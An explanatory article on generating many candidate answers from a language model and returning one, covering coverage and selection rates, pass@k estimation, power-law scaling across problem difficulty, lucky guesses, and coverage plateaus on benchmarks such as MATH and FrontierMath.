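# Generating many candidate answers and returning one: coverage, diversity and selection in test-time scaling

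## What are the two factors in generating many answers and returning one?

A large language model is a program that continues text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Given a question and the text it has written so far, the model computes a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the answer is complete. Because the pick is random, the same question can produce a different answer each time. A setting called temperature makes the pick more or less random. At temperature zero, or "greedy" decoding, the software always takes the most probable token. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes how commercial services still return varying text at that setting.

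A developer can use more computing time on a question after the model is trained, which is known as test-time scaling. One of the simplest ways to do this is to have the model answer the same question many times and then return one of the answers. Each complete answer is called a sample, or candidate.

The benefit of generating many answers is clearest on problems that the model solves only sometimes. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021), which introduced OpenAI's programming model Codex, shows three problems on which a single attempt succeeded with probability 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. Ten independent attempts at the second problem include at least one success with probability 1 − 0.83^10, or about 0.84. The third problem needs many more attempts, since even a hundred raise the probability to only about 0.39.

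The second factor is choosing which candidate to return. If only one of a hundred programs works, they are not much use to somebody who can't tell which one it is. A verifier is anything that accepts, rejects or scores a candidate, such as a proof checker, a set of unit tests that run a program on inputs with known outputs, or another language model. In best-of-n, the developer draws n samples and returns the one that a scorer rates highest. The scorer is often a reward model, which is a model trained to grade answers. Majority voting (also called "self-consistency") needs no scorer and returns the most frequent final answer.

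### Coverage times selection rate

Coverage is the share of problems on which at least one of the samples is correct. Selection is the choice of the candidate to return, made without being told which candidates are correct. The selection rate is the share of covered problems on which the choice falls on a correct candidate. Then

accuracy = coverage × selection rate.

This is an identity and needs no statistical assumptions. If the returned answer is always one of the samples, a correct return requires a correct sample, so every problem answered correctly is also a covered problem. The selection rate is the number of correctly answered problems divided by the number of covered ones, so multiplying it by coverage, the fraction of problems that are covered, gives accuracy. *Correct but Unselectable* (Ma, Tang and colleagues, 2026) states the result for "extractive" selectors, which pick a candidate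 from the pool. The result need not hold for a model that reads all the candidates and then writes a new answer, because that answer could be right when every candidate is wrong, and accuracy could then exceed coverage.

They also print a multiple-choice question on which coverage succeeds but selection fails. The correct option was J. Of eight candidates, three chose A, one chose J, one chose F and three had no readable final answer. The problem counts as covered because one candidate chose J, but a majority vote returns A.

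Suppose a model faces 100 problems, its samples cover 80 of them, and the selection method returns a correct answer on 60. Accuracy is 60% and the selection rate is 60/80, or 75%. Drawing more samples then raises coverage to 90 problems, but the number answered correctly rises only to 61. Coverage has grown by ten percentage points and accuracy by one, so the selection rate falls to 61/90, or about 68%.

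The selector may do as well as before on the original 80 problems, getting the same 60 right, but get only one of the ten new ones right. This is plausible because the correct answer tends to be rare in the pool for problems that become covered only after many samples. With a single sample, the selection rate is always 100% because there is nothing to choose between. Adding samples to a pool can never reduce coverage, but it can give the selector more wrong answers to choose from.

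*Self-Repulsive Sampling for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) splits a change in accuracy into two contributions that add up to it exactly. The contribution from coverage is the change in coverage times the average of the old and new selection rates, and the contribution from selection is the change in selection rate times the average of the old and new coverage. In the invented example, the extra coverage contributes about +7.1 points and the poorer selection about −6.1. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) uses the difference between coverage and majority-vote accuracy, which it calls the "identifiability gap". These are the problems for which the model generates a correct answer but the majority vote doesn't return it. In the example, the corresponding gap grows from 20 problems to 29.

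Real results can look worse than the invented ones. In *Where Do Test-Time Scaling and Training Fall Short in Individual Stance Prediction?*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had models predict which position a particular user of the forum Hacker News would take in a discussion, given that user's earlier comments. With Google's Gemini Flash, a method that asks for several different answers, each with a probability, covered the true position on 73.2% of the tasks, but the final choice was correct on only 34.8% of those. A method that samples repeatedly and looks for agreement covered the true position on just 33.8% of the tasks and chose correctly on 81% of those. Multiplying the two rates gives an overall accuracy of about 25% for the first method and 27% for the second.

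However, the agreement method's four samples contained only about 1.3 distinct answers on average, so many tasks left little to choose between, and the 81% shouldn't be read as skill at choosing. The varied method offered nearly four distinct answers per task, and a random pick among four would be right a quarter of the time. A selection rate depends on both the selector and the pool of answers, so a fair comparison of selectors requires giving them the same pool.

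*ScaleDiag* (2026) reports the same split on a very different task, giving the screen coordinates of the button or field that an instruction refers to. Across four models, eight samples covered 5.1 to 11.0 percentage points more items than a single greedy answer got right. Returning the sample closest to the others changed accuracy by −1.4 to +0.3 points. On many of the newly covered items, only one or two of the eight samples were correct, and a rule that favours the biggest cluster will usually not select those correct samples.

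Selection can still succeed. On SWE-bench Verified, a test made of real software bugs, *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) compared several ways of choosing among eight candidates. Simple rules left much of the coverage unused, while comparing candidates in pairs closed most of the remaining gap between accuracy and coverage. With a perfect verifier, which accepts every correct candidate and no incorrect one, the selection rate is 100% and accuracy equals coverage.

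### Estimating coverage: pass@k

Coverage depends on the number of samples, so researchers usually report it as pass@k, the estimated probability that at least one of k samples is correct, averaged over problems. One way to measure it is to draw k samples per problem and count the problems with at least one correct sample. Chen and colleagues credit this earlier method to Kulal and colleagues (2019) and point out that its result is noisy, meaning that another draw of k samples might give quite a different number.

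Their remedy is to draw more samples than needed, N in total (they used 200 per problem, for k up to 100), count the c correct ones, and compute

pass@k = 1 − C(N−c, k) / C(N, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The denominator counts all the groups of k samples that one could take from the N. The numerator counts the groups that consist entirely of wrong samples. The formula is therefore the share of all possible groups that include a success, and it uses every sample instead of one arbitrary group.

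If c = 2 of N = 8 samples are correct and k = 4, there are C(8, 4) = 70 groups of four, of which C(6, 4) = 15 contain no correct sample. The other 55 contain at least one, so the estimate is 55/70, about 0.79. If five of the eight samples were correct, every group of four would contain at least one of them, and the estimate would be 1.

It is tempting to skip the counting, estimate the success rate of a single attempt as p = 2/8 = 0.25, and put that into 1 − (1 − p)^k. This gives 0.68. Chen and colleagues show that the shortcut is biased, and the bias is downward: because (1 − p)^k is a convex function of p, random error in the estimate of p makes the failure probability too large on average. The counting formula has no such bias. Under independent sampling, c follows a binomial distribution with success probability p. Weighting C(N−c, k)/C(N, k) by the probability of each c and simplifying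 the factorials turns the sum into

(1 − p)^k × Σ C(N−k, c) p^c (1 − p)^(N−k−c).

The sum is the total probability of a binomial distribution over N − k trials, so it equals 1. This leaves (1 − p)^k, the probability that k independent samples all fail.

Coverage has to be calculated for each problem before averaging over problems. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) shows why with an example in which half the problems have p = 0, half have p = 1, and the model gets two samples for each. True coverage is 1/2, since the model never solves the problems with p = 0. Averaging p to 1/2 first and then applying the formula gives 1 − (1/2)^2 = 3/4. Predicting the effect of repeated sampling therefore requires knowing how success rates are spread across problems, not just the average single-attempt score.

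### How the two-factor account developed

Chen and colleagues had already considered both factors in 2021. They describe pass@k as the score of an oracle that knows the unit tests in advance, and then ask what a user without an oracle would get. Their strongest model solved 37.7% of the problems with one sample and covered 77.5% with 100 samples. Returning the sample with the highest average token log-probability solved 44.5%, a selection rate of about 57% (44.5/77.5).

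A few months later Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, trained a model to choose among candidate answers. They released GSM8K, a set of 8,500 school mathematics problems, and had a fine-tuned version of GPT-3 write 100 solutions to each training problem. They marked each solution right or wrong by its final answer and trained a second model, the verifier, to predict whether a solution was right. At test time the generator again wrote 100 solutions, and the system returned the one the verifier scored highest. A generator with 6 billion parameters and a verifier of the same size slightly outperformed a fine-tuned model of 175 billion parameters that answered once. Further training of the generator kept improving its single guess but reduced the share of problems solved within 100 guesses, which Cobbe and colleagues attributed to "poor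 coverage of the solution space", so they stopped after two passes through the data.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, dropped the trained verifier. They prompted the model with examples of step-by-step reasoning, sampled many reasoned answers and chose the most common final answer, ignoring the reasoning. With 40 samples per question, Google's PaLM-540B scored 74.4% on GSM8K, up from 56.5% with greedy decoding. This method of selection relies on the hypothesis that correct lines of reasoning, even when they differ, reach the same answer more often than mistaken ones do. The hypothesis can be false for a given problem, as with the three votes for A above.

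*Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi and colleagues, 2022) describes a DeepMind system for programming contests that generated up to a million samples per problem but could submit only ten. The system first discarded programs that failed the example tests in the problem statement, which removed about 99% of them but could still leave tens of thousands. It then grouped programs that behaved identically on newly generated inputs and submitted one from each group, starting with the largest. To measure search and selection separately, Li and colleagues reported both pass@k, which allows all k samples to be submitted, and 10@k, which allows only ten of the k. With a million samples from the largest model, grouping raised the share of validation problems solved from 31.8% to 34.2%. This gain came from selection, because grouping adds no programs to the pool.

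*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) introduced the terms "coverage" and "precision" for the two properties that determine whether repeated sampling works. Precision is the ability to identify the correct samples in the collection. With up to 10,000 samples per problem, coverage kept growing long after results from voting and reward models had levelled off. Later papers mostly call the second property "selection". Older names are also still used: "oracle accuracy" or "Oracle@8" for coverage, and "conversion" or "selectivity" for the selection rate.

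By 2026 the two-factor account was standard enough for Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) to include it as background in *Certain Head, Uncertain Tail*. Their survey of related work states that test-time scaling depends on whether the samples cover the correct answer and whether it can be identified. Their own method, which varies the model's internal routing, targets coverage. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, it raised one Qwen3 model's coverage with 32 samples from 85.4% to 91.9%, and its best-of-n accuracy from 59.1% to 62.6%. Dividing accuracy by coverage gives selection rates of about 69% before and 68% after. Accuracy therefore rose by more than half as many points as coverage, unlike in the screen-coordinate results.

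### Many answers or one longer answer

A model can also spend more computing time on a question by making a single answer longer. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) distinguishes sequential scaling, where later computation builds on earlier computation, as in a long reasoning trace, from parallel scaling, where the computations run independently. One sequential technique stops the model from ending its reasoning and appends the word "Wait", so that it continues and may find its own mistake. Longer reasoning is meant to raise p, the chance that one sample is correct, while repeated sampling leaves p unchanged and increases the number of tries. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) describes the sequential approach as the dominant one.

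Studies that compared parallel sampling with longer reasoning at equal token budgets have reached opposite results. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) found that, with a budget of 16,000 tokens, several parallel reasoning traces gave around 22% more accuracy than one trace in which the model was repeatedly told to keep thinking. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) tested a task that requires carrying out many steps in a row. With the same number of tokens, a majority vote over short answers from Google's Gemma3 12B did worse than the same model reasoning step by step.

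The two experiments made different comparisons, so their results conflict less than they seem to. The first compared several reasoned answers with one whose reasoning had been lengthened, while the second compared many answers without reasoning with one that had it. Some reasoning seems to help more than generating many answers without it, at least on tasks with many dependent steps. Past a certain length, a fresh attempt may be a better use of compute than more reasoning.

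*Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026) describes a hybrid of these approaches. It keeps a set of N answers, writes each new answer after showing the model a few random ones from the previous round, and returns one from the last round. The product formula still holds for that last set, but the expression 1 − (1 − p)^k does not, because it assumes independent attempts and a model that has just read its earlier answers may repeat them.

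## How does coverage grow as more samples are drawn?

In 2024, Brown and colleagues systematically measured how coverage grows on five tasks: GSM8K and the harder MATH (mathematics problems with a numerical or symbolic answer), CodeContests (programming contests), MiniF2F-MATH (proofs in the proof-checking language Lean) and SWE-bench Lite (repairing a bug in a real code repository). On the first four, they drew 10,000 independent samples for each of 128 to 140 problems, using Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Llama-3-70B-Instruct. On SWE-bench Lite they drew at most 250 per problem, because each attempt is a long exchange with a code-editing tool.

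Coverage rose with more samples on all five tasks. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of the SWE-bench Lite problems with one attempt and 56% with 250, while the best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%. Llama-3-8B-Instruct covered 82.9% of the MATH problems with 100 samples and 98.44% with 10,000. The weakest models showed the largest relative gains. Gemma-2B went from 0.02% to 7.1% on CodeContests, a factor of more than 300, and Pythia-160M went from 0.27% to 57% on MATH.

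The Pythia models were the exception, with no growth in coverage on CodeContests. Brown and colleagues ran all eight, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, and none solved a single problem in 10,000 attempts. They suspect that Pythia's training data contained too little code. In theory, a model that gives every possible text some probability would reach full coverage with unlimited samples, but the number needed can be far beyond any budget.

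To describe the curves, Brown and colleagues fitted

c ≈ exp(a·k^b)

where c is coverage, k is the number of samples, and a and b are constants for a given model and task. Both constants are negative when coverage rises towards 1. The first sets the starting point, since c = exp(a) at k = 1, and the second sets how quickly the curve climbs. A curve through the two SWE-bench Lite figures above has a ≈ −1.84 and b ≈ −0.21. It gives 27% at five samples, where the measured value was 29.6%, and would give about 76% at 10,000, which nobody tested. The formula fitted most of the curves well, but some, such as Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MiniF2F-MATH, departed from it visibly.

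Coverage curves for models in the same family also had roughly the same shape, shifted sideways, when plotted against the number of samples on a logarithmic axis. Going from 20% to 40% coverage, for example, therefore requires multiplying the number of samples by about the same factor for a small model as for a large one, although the small model needs many more samples to reach 20%.

### Why the average follows a power law

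Taking logarithms of the fitted formula gives −log c ≈ |a|·k^(−|b|). This is a power law, so every doubling of k multiplies −log c by the same factor. When coverage is close to 1, −log c nearly equals 1 − c, the share of problems still unsolved. The formula therefore implies that this share shrinks as a power of the number of samples.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, pointed out that this power law is odd, because the probability that all k samples fail on a single problem, (1 − p)^k, declines exponentially. Each additional sample removes the same fraction of the remaining failure probability, whereas under a power law it takes a doubling of the samples to do so, which is much slower. In the records of the Pythia models on 128 MATH problems, they found that failure declined exponentially on each problem, but the average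 over the problems still followed a power law.

This happens because the problems differ enormously in difficulty. Suppose a benchmark has three problems, with success rates of 0.5, 0.01 and 0.0001. The middle columns give the probability of at least one success on each problem, and the last column gives their average, which is the expected coverage.

| Samples | p = 0.5 | p = 0.01 | p = 0.0001 | Coverage |
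|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1% | 0.01% | 17% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 9.6% | 0.1% | 37% |
| 100 | 100% | 63% | 1% | 55% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 9.5% | 70% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 100% | 63% | 88% |

Coverage rises by 15 to 20 points with each tenfold increase in samples, which is close to a straight line on a logarithmic axis. But each individual problem goes from almost certainly unsolved to almost certainly solved over about a hundredfold increase. The easiest problem stops adding to coverage after ten samples, and by then the next easiest has started to add to it.

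Schaeffer and colleagues turn this into a theorem. Let f(p) be the density of success rates across problems, meaning that f(p) is large where many problems have a success rate near p. The average probability of failure after k samples is

∫ (1 − p)^k f(p) dp, taken from p = 0 to p = 1.

For large k, the factor (1 − p)^k is practically zero unless p is about 1/k or smaller, so only the hardest problems still count. In that region (1 − p)^k is very close to e^(−kp). Now suppose that near zero the density has the form f(p) ≈ C·p^(b−1), for some positive constants C and b (this b is positive, unlike the one in the fitted formula). Substituting u = kp gives

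∫ e^(−kp) C p^(b−1) dp = C k^(−b) ∫ u^(b−1) e^(−u) du = C Γ(b) k^(−b).

The last integral is the gamma function Γ(b), which does not depend on k. The average failure probability therefore falls as k^(−b), and the exponent b depends only on how the very hard problems are distributed.

If success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, then b = 1 and the average failure rate after k samples is exactly 1/(k + 1), so doubling the samples roughly halves the share of problems left unsolved. With b = 0.3, many more problems have success rates near zero, and halving the unsolved share takes about ten times as many samples.

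Conversely, a second theorem shows that if the average follows a power law with exponent b, then under mild conditions the density near zero must have the form p^(b−1). The power law therefore comes from how a particular model's success rates are distributed across the problems, so a different benchmark or a better-trained model can have a different exponent, or no power law. If every problem's success rate is at least some positive minimum, failure eventually falls exponentially, as in the three-problem benchmark, where coverage is practically 100% at 100,000 samples. *When More Sampling Hurts* notes that if the model has no chance of solving a fraction π₀ of the problems, coverage levels off at 1 − π₀.

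The same mechanism appears in a mathematical model simple enough to solve. *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (2026) analyses pass@k for a linear predictor whose test cases differ in how noisy their targets are. The noisiest cases account for most of the failures that remain at large k.

### What the spread of difficulty does to a benchmark score

Differences between problems also limit how precisely repeated samples can measure a model's average accuracy. Two samples on the same randomly chosen problem tend to be both right or both wrong, because they share that problem's difficulty. *When More Sampling Hurts* analyzes this with a tool from survey statistics, where interviewing everyone in one household yields less information than interviewing the same number of strangers, because members of a household resemble each other.

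The tool is the intraclass correlation ρ. If s is the average success rate over all problems, ρ is the variance of the success rates divided by s(1 − s). It equals 0 when every problem has the same success rate, and 1 when the model always solves some problems and never solves the rest. The number of correct answers among n samples on one problem then has variance n·s(1 − s) from the individual samples, plus n(n − 1)·ρ·s(1 − s) from the pairs. Dividing the total by n² gives the variance of the fraction correct, which equals s(1 − s)/n_eff with

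n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

This is the effective number of samples, meaning how many samples, each on a fresh problem, would estimate the average accuracy equally well. As n grows, it approaches 1/ρ, which the paper calls the correlation ceiling. In Brown and colleagues' records, ρ lay between 0.41 and 0.61, so even 10,000 samples on one problem would estimate the average accuracy only about as well as two samples on separate problems.

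For Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH, s was 0.27 and ρ was 0.48. With one sample on each of 128 problems, the standard error of the estimated accuracy is about 3.9 percentage points. With 10,000 samples on each, it is about 2.7 points. Adding another 128 or so problems and sampling each once would give about the same improvement with far fewer samples. These standard errors are for accuracy on the wider population of problems from which the benchmark is drawn. For accuracy on those 128 problems alone, more samples keep making the estimate more precise.

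Coverage keeps growing despite the ceiling, but the correlation slows it down. Two independent attempts, each with a success rate of 0.27, would produce at least one success 47% of the time, whereas 10,000 samples from this model covered 98% of the problems. If every problem had the average success rate of 0.27, ten samples would have covered about 96% of them, but the model covered only 82.9% with a hundred.

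These correlations are between problems of different difficulty and don't show that repeated samples on one problem influence each other. *When More Sampling Hurts* tested that separately, using five sessions in which a small Llama model answered the same 500 problems 256 times each. Beyond the expected random variation, a problem's success rate barely changed from one session to the next (a within-problem correlation of about 0.0007). The formula (1 − p)^k, with a fixed p for each problem, therefore describes ordinary repeated sampling well.

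### Forecasting coverage from a smaller number of samples

Drawing 10,000 samples per problem takes a lot of compute, so researchers have looked for ways to predict the curve from fewer. The simplest is to compute pass@k for the values of k that the data allow, plot the logarithms and extend a straight line. Schaeffer and colleagues proposed estimating the distribution of success rates instead, and calculating the rest of the curve from it. A problem with no successes in 100 samples might have a success rate of 0.005 or of 0.000001. Their method fits the distribution so that the right share of problems falls below 1/100, without estimating a rate for each one, and the rest of the fit determines the distribution's shape in that range.

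The two methods agreed closely on the power law's exponent when fitted to all the Pythia data on MATH. But on artificial data with a known exponent, the new method's relative error was about a tenth of the straight-line method's. The straight-line method would have needed roughly 100 to 10,000 times as many samples to match it.

Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, found problems with both methods. The points on the straight-line plot all come from the same samples, so their errors are correlated, and some points are more reliable than others. The slope at small k can also differ from the slope at large k. Suppose the failure rate is 0.9/k + 0.1/k^0.2. It falls from 100% to about 15% over the first ten samples, and extending that line to k = 1,000 predicts a failure rate of 0.4%. The true value is 2.6%, because by then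 nearly all of the failure rate comes from the second term, which shrinks slowly. In practice, the extended lines sometimes predicted pass rates above 100%. The method of Schaeffer and colleagues did better, but it underestimated coverage at large k because the way it sorts success rates into bins exaggerates the number of very hard problems.

Their replacement assumes that success rates follow a beta distribution, a family of curves on the interval from 0 to 1 with two parameters, α and β, which can pile up near either end. The number of successes on each problem then follows what statisticians call a beta-binomial distribution. The method chooses the α and β that make the observed counts most probable, and calculates

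pass@k = 1 − B(α, β + k) / B(α, β),

where B is the beta function. Since it works with the counts directly, it does not have to treat a problem with zero successes as having p = 0.

Kazdan and colleagues also changed how samples are allocated. Each new sample goes to the problem with the fewest successes so far, with ties going to the problem with the fewest attempts. This favors hard problems, because whether an easy problem has a success rate of 0.25 or 0.75 makes almost no difference to coverage at k = 1,000. Their formula for the ideal allocation gives the most samples to problems with a success rate near 1/(2k), which is 0.0005 for k = 1,000. With 10,000 samples in total, or about 70 to 80 per problem, their forecasts for MATH and CodeContests were closer to the measured curves than those of the earlier methods. They could not isolate how much of the gain on real data came from the new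 allocation. On artificial data, the new allocation helped most when a few very hard problems were mixed with many easy ones.

A more basic obstacle, stated as a theorem in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (Singh and Singh, 2026), is that two benchmarks can produce identical results at n samples per problem and still differ at larger k. The average failure rate after k samples is the average of (1 − p)^k, which expands into a polynomial and so depends on the averages of p, p² and so on up to p^k. Data with n samples per problem reveal these averages only up to p^n, and adding more problems of the same kind doesn't help. With one sample per problem, for instance, the earlier benchmark with half its problems certain and half impossible looks the same as one where every p is 0.5, and a second sample per problem is needed to tell them apart.

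Singh and Singh used the 10,000-sample records to test how precisely 16 samples per problem could have predicted the failure rate at k = 1,000. For Llama-3-70B-Instruct on MATH, the data would have been compatible with any rate from 0.003% to 7.6%, a factor of more than 2,600. The actual rate was 3.1%. On CodeContests the range was 50% to 78%, a factor of about 1.5. With 64 samples per problem, the ranges shrank to about 3% of their value on MATH and to almost nothing on CodeContests. These calculations leave out the noise from having only about 130 problems, so the real uncertainty would be greater.

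Singh and Singh also tested the beta-binomial forecast, fitted to results at 64 samples. On MATH, it predicted failure rates that were 33% and 43% too high for the two Llama models. That is an error of one or two points in coverage, which is good enough for many purposes. On GSM8K, it predicted a failure rate of 0.001%, against an estimate of 0.21% from the full data. All but one of the 127 GSM8K problems had success rates above 0.2, and the remaining problem had a rate of 0.0013. That problem accounts for essentially all the failure at k = 1,000, but a smooth curve fitted to the easy problems gives almost no probability to a success rate that low. Singh and Singh recommend publishing parametric forecasts next to the range that the data allow without the parametric assumption.

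Results from repeated sampling can also be used to predict single-attempt accuracy. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) treats extra attempts as a kind of hint that makes a benchmark easier, and counts each doubling of the number of attempts, k, as one more unit of hint. It fits a single formula to the results of several model sizes at several values of k, then uses the formula to predict how larger models will score with one attempt. These predictions were generally better than a baseline's, but worse than those of the paper's main method, which combines several kinds of hint.

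### Lucky guesses and unsound reasoning

On a mathematics benchmark, a problem usually counts as covered if at least one sample ends with the reference answer. A model can reach that answer through wrong reasoning or none at all, which is a serious possibility with 10,000 samples per problem. Brown and colleagues checked for this by hand-grading 105 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's correct answers to GSM8K problems, and found sound reasoning in more than 90% of them. Even on problems that the model got right at most 10% of the time, the reasoning was sound in 11 of 12 solutions, excluding one problem with a faulty reference answer.

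The faulty problem shows how an answer key can mislead in both directions. Llama-3-70B-Instruct never produced the listed answer in 10,000 attempts, and this was the only problem in the GSM8K sample that it failed to cover. The smaller model did produce it at least three times, and so received credit for matching a mistake. Test suites can also reject good work. Brown and colleagues ran the CodeContests tests on solutions that the dataset itself lists as correct, and for 35 of 122 problems at least one of those solutions failed. (Wrong programs that pass their tests are the opposite error, and a more dangerous one when a system has to choose what to return.)

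Yona, Honovich and colleagues (2024), in *Keep Guessing?*, measured how much coverage is possible without reading the question. Their baseline lists the most common answers in the benchmark's training set and submits the first k for every problem. On the same 128 MATH problems, a thousand such guesses covered 73%, because many of the answers are common values such as small whole numbers. Every Pythia model did worse than this list. The increase for Pythia-160M on MATH, from 0.27% to 57%, is therefore no evidence that the model can do competition mathematics. Yona and colleagues also read ten solutions by the largest Pythia model that ended in the right answer, and the reasoning was wrong in nine. In one, about two cyclists riding towards each other, the model made up a riding time, arrived at 10 = 4x and concluded that x = 5, which happens to be the correct distance.

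Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a strong model, covered 97% of the problems with 1,000 samples, including about nine-tenths of those that the list of common answers missed. When Yona and colleagues combined ten samples from this model with 990 guesses from the list, coverage was 91%. They conclude that most of the benefit comes from the first few samples. That is fair in percentage points, but the mixed strategy left three times as many problems unsolved as 1,000 real samples did. The list also has an advantage because its thousand answers are all different, while some of a model's samples repeat. On a set of factual questions about people, places and other entities, the list even beat the models at large k, because some kinds of question have few possible answers.

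Lucky guesses also matter for the power law, because it depends on problems with success rates near zero, where they make the most difference. The clearest evidence for the law comes from the Pythia models on MATH. The derivation still holds, since it applies to whatever the checker counts as a success, but the fitted exponents for these models may partly reflect how often a weak model gets a problem right by guessing a common answer.

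Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, had people check solutions step by step. The solutions came from six Llama and Qwen models on three sets of problems, ranging from ordinary competition questions to olympiad level. A solution whose answer matched the reference counted as a false positive if it skipped an essential step, used faulty logic, miscalculated or misunderstood a concept, but not if it contained only minor slips that did not affect the result. False positives appeared with every model, dataset and sampling method, did not become rarer as more samples were drawn, and distorted coverage more than any other measure.

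Lucky guesses can raise coverage because only one sample has to match the correct answer. Suppose a model can't solve a problem but hits the right answer by accident an average of once per thousand samples. Its accuracy on that problem is 0.1%, which hardly affects its average accuracy across problems. But with 1,000 samples, the problem has a 63% chance of counting as covered.

Reading solutions by hand is slow, so some researchers have another model do it. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) defines a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@k (CoT is "chain of thought", the written reasoning). It uses the same formula as pass@k but counts a sample as correct only if both the answer and the reasoning are correct. Its accuracy depends on whatever judges the reasoning. When Wang and colleagues compared three models, including GPT-4o,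 with their human checkers, none of the models was satisfactory at finding the flawed solutions.

In a later audit, *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo, 2026) introduced controlled errors into 720 solutions with correct answers. Three judge models accepted 93%, 98% and 90% of the original solutions. Changing a number in the middle of the reasoning to a wrong one made no measurable difference, with acceptance at 93%, 98% and 92%. When only the final answer was wrong, acceptance dropped to 18%, 34% and 71%. The first two judges were mostly checking whether the reasoning agreed with the answer, and the third, which the original measure used, accepted most wrong answers as well.

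The same audit found that the difference between ordinary pass@64 and the judged version was 19.7 points for Qwen2.5 models and only 4.1 points for the newer Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 models. The newer models may guess less, but the smaller difference doesn't establish this, because the judges overlook wrong steps and the newer models' solutions may simply look more convincing.

### Problems that stay unsolved

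If coverage follows a power law, it should keep rising as more samples are drawn. Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe (2025), in *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling*, found a case where it stopped. They tested Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, on the 30 problems of the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition. Coverage rose steadily up to 1,024 samples per problem. At 13,312 samples, the model appeared to have solved a few more problems. They used GPT-5 to check the new solutions against human-written ones, and none passed. With those solutions removed, thirteen times as many samples yielded no additional solved problems.

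AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so guessing uniformly at random would hit a given answer with probability 64% in 1,024 tries, and almost certainly in 13,312. A model's guesses are less evenly spread, but lucky hits are still unsurprising with this many samples.

The evidence for the plateau itself is thinner, because it comes from one small model on 30 problems, and an AI judge, GPT-5, decided which solutions counted. The judges in the audit by Taşaltı and colleagues erred mainly by accepting bad reasoning, which would have hidden a plateau rather than created one. GPT-5 was not in that audit, and it had reference solutions to compare with. But the audited judges also rejected between 2% and 10% of undamaged solutions, and when a hard problem has only one or two correct samples, a single wrong rejection can remove it from the count. Wu and colleagues also got the same model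 to solve some of the remaining problems by sampling at other temperatures, so the plateau is not the limit of what the model can do.

The FrontierMath benchmark is a cleaner test because the answers to its very difficult problems are typically large integers or complicated expressions, which are hard to guess. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) describes 32 runs of GPT-5 on 290 of these problems. Coverage rose from 29% with one run to 46% with 32. Each doubling added less than the one before, from 5.4 percentage points for the second run down to 1.5 points for going from 16 runs to 32.

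Under a pure power law for failure, gains shrink as fewer problems remain, but each doubling of the number of runs should solve the same fraction of the problems still unsolved. By Epoch AI's counts, the five doublings from 1 to 32 runs solved about 8%, 7%, 5%, 4% and 2.5% of them. The fraction would fall like this if GPT-5 had no realistic chance on a large share of the problems, although 32 runs are few for judging a law that holds only at large k.

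Epoch AI then picked ten problems that no run of any model had solved and gave GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each, but it solved none. This rules out the possibility that many such problems needed only a few more attempts, but some could still have small success rates. A problem with p = 0.005 would remain unsolved after 100 attempts about 61% of the time. Epoch AI makes a similar point with a problem that requires ten steps, each of which the model gets right half the time. The model would need 709 samples for an even chance of solving it, and Epoch AI would still regard the problem as within reach.

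Epoch AI extrapolated the shrinking gains and estimated that GPT-5 would level off below 50%, and that all the models it had tested would together stay below 70%. Those estimates applied to the models of October 2025. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 later scored 87% on the same difficulty tiers in Epoch AI's tests. Part of the difference comes from a corrected version of the benchmark, on which scores rose across models, according to Digital Applied (2026).

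The same thing happened on the benchmark's hardest tier, which has 48 problems. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that ten runs of GPT-5.4 covered 38% of these problems, and that all runs of all models up to then had together solved 42%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the tier.

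## Which differences between samples raise coverage?

Pressing a chatbot's regenerate button ten times usually produces ten different texts, but many of them repeat the same idea. *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* (2026) explains that this happens because the software generates each answer independently, so several can fall in the same high-probability region. If a model uses one wrong method 95% of the time on some problem, about 95 of 100 samples will contain the same mistake.

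*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) uses the term "self-consistent error" for the extreme case, in which the greedy answer is wrong and fifteen random samples all give an equivalent answer. The model may still have some chance of answering correctly. If that chance were 5% per sample, all fifteen samples would be wrong 46% of the time.

Wu, Goyal and Raghunathan (2025), in *Mode-Conditioning Unlocks Superior Test-Time Scaling*, studied this repetition in Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. They trained models on solutions from depth-first search, which follows one line of moves to its end before trying another, and breadth-first search, which compares many first moves before going deeper. On many puzzles, nearly all the samples from these models used just one of the two methods. Training on equal numbers of solutions from each method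 reduced the imbalance but didn't remove it.

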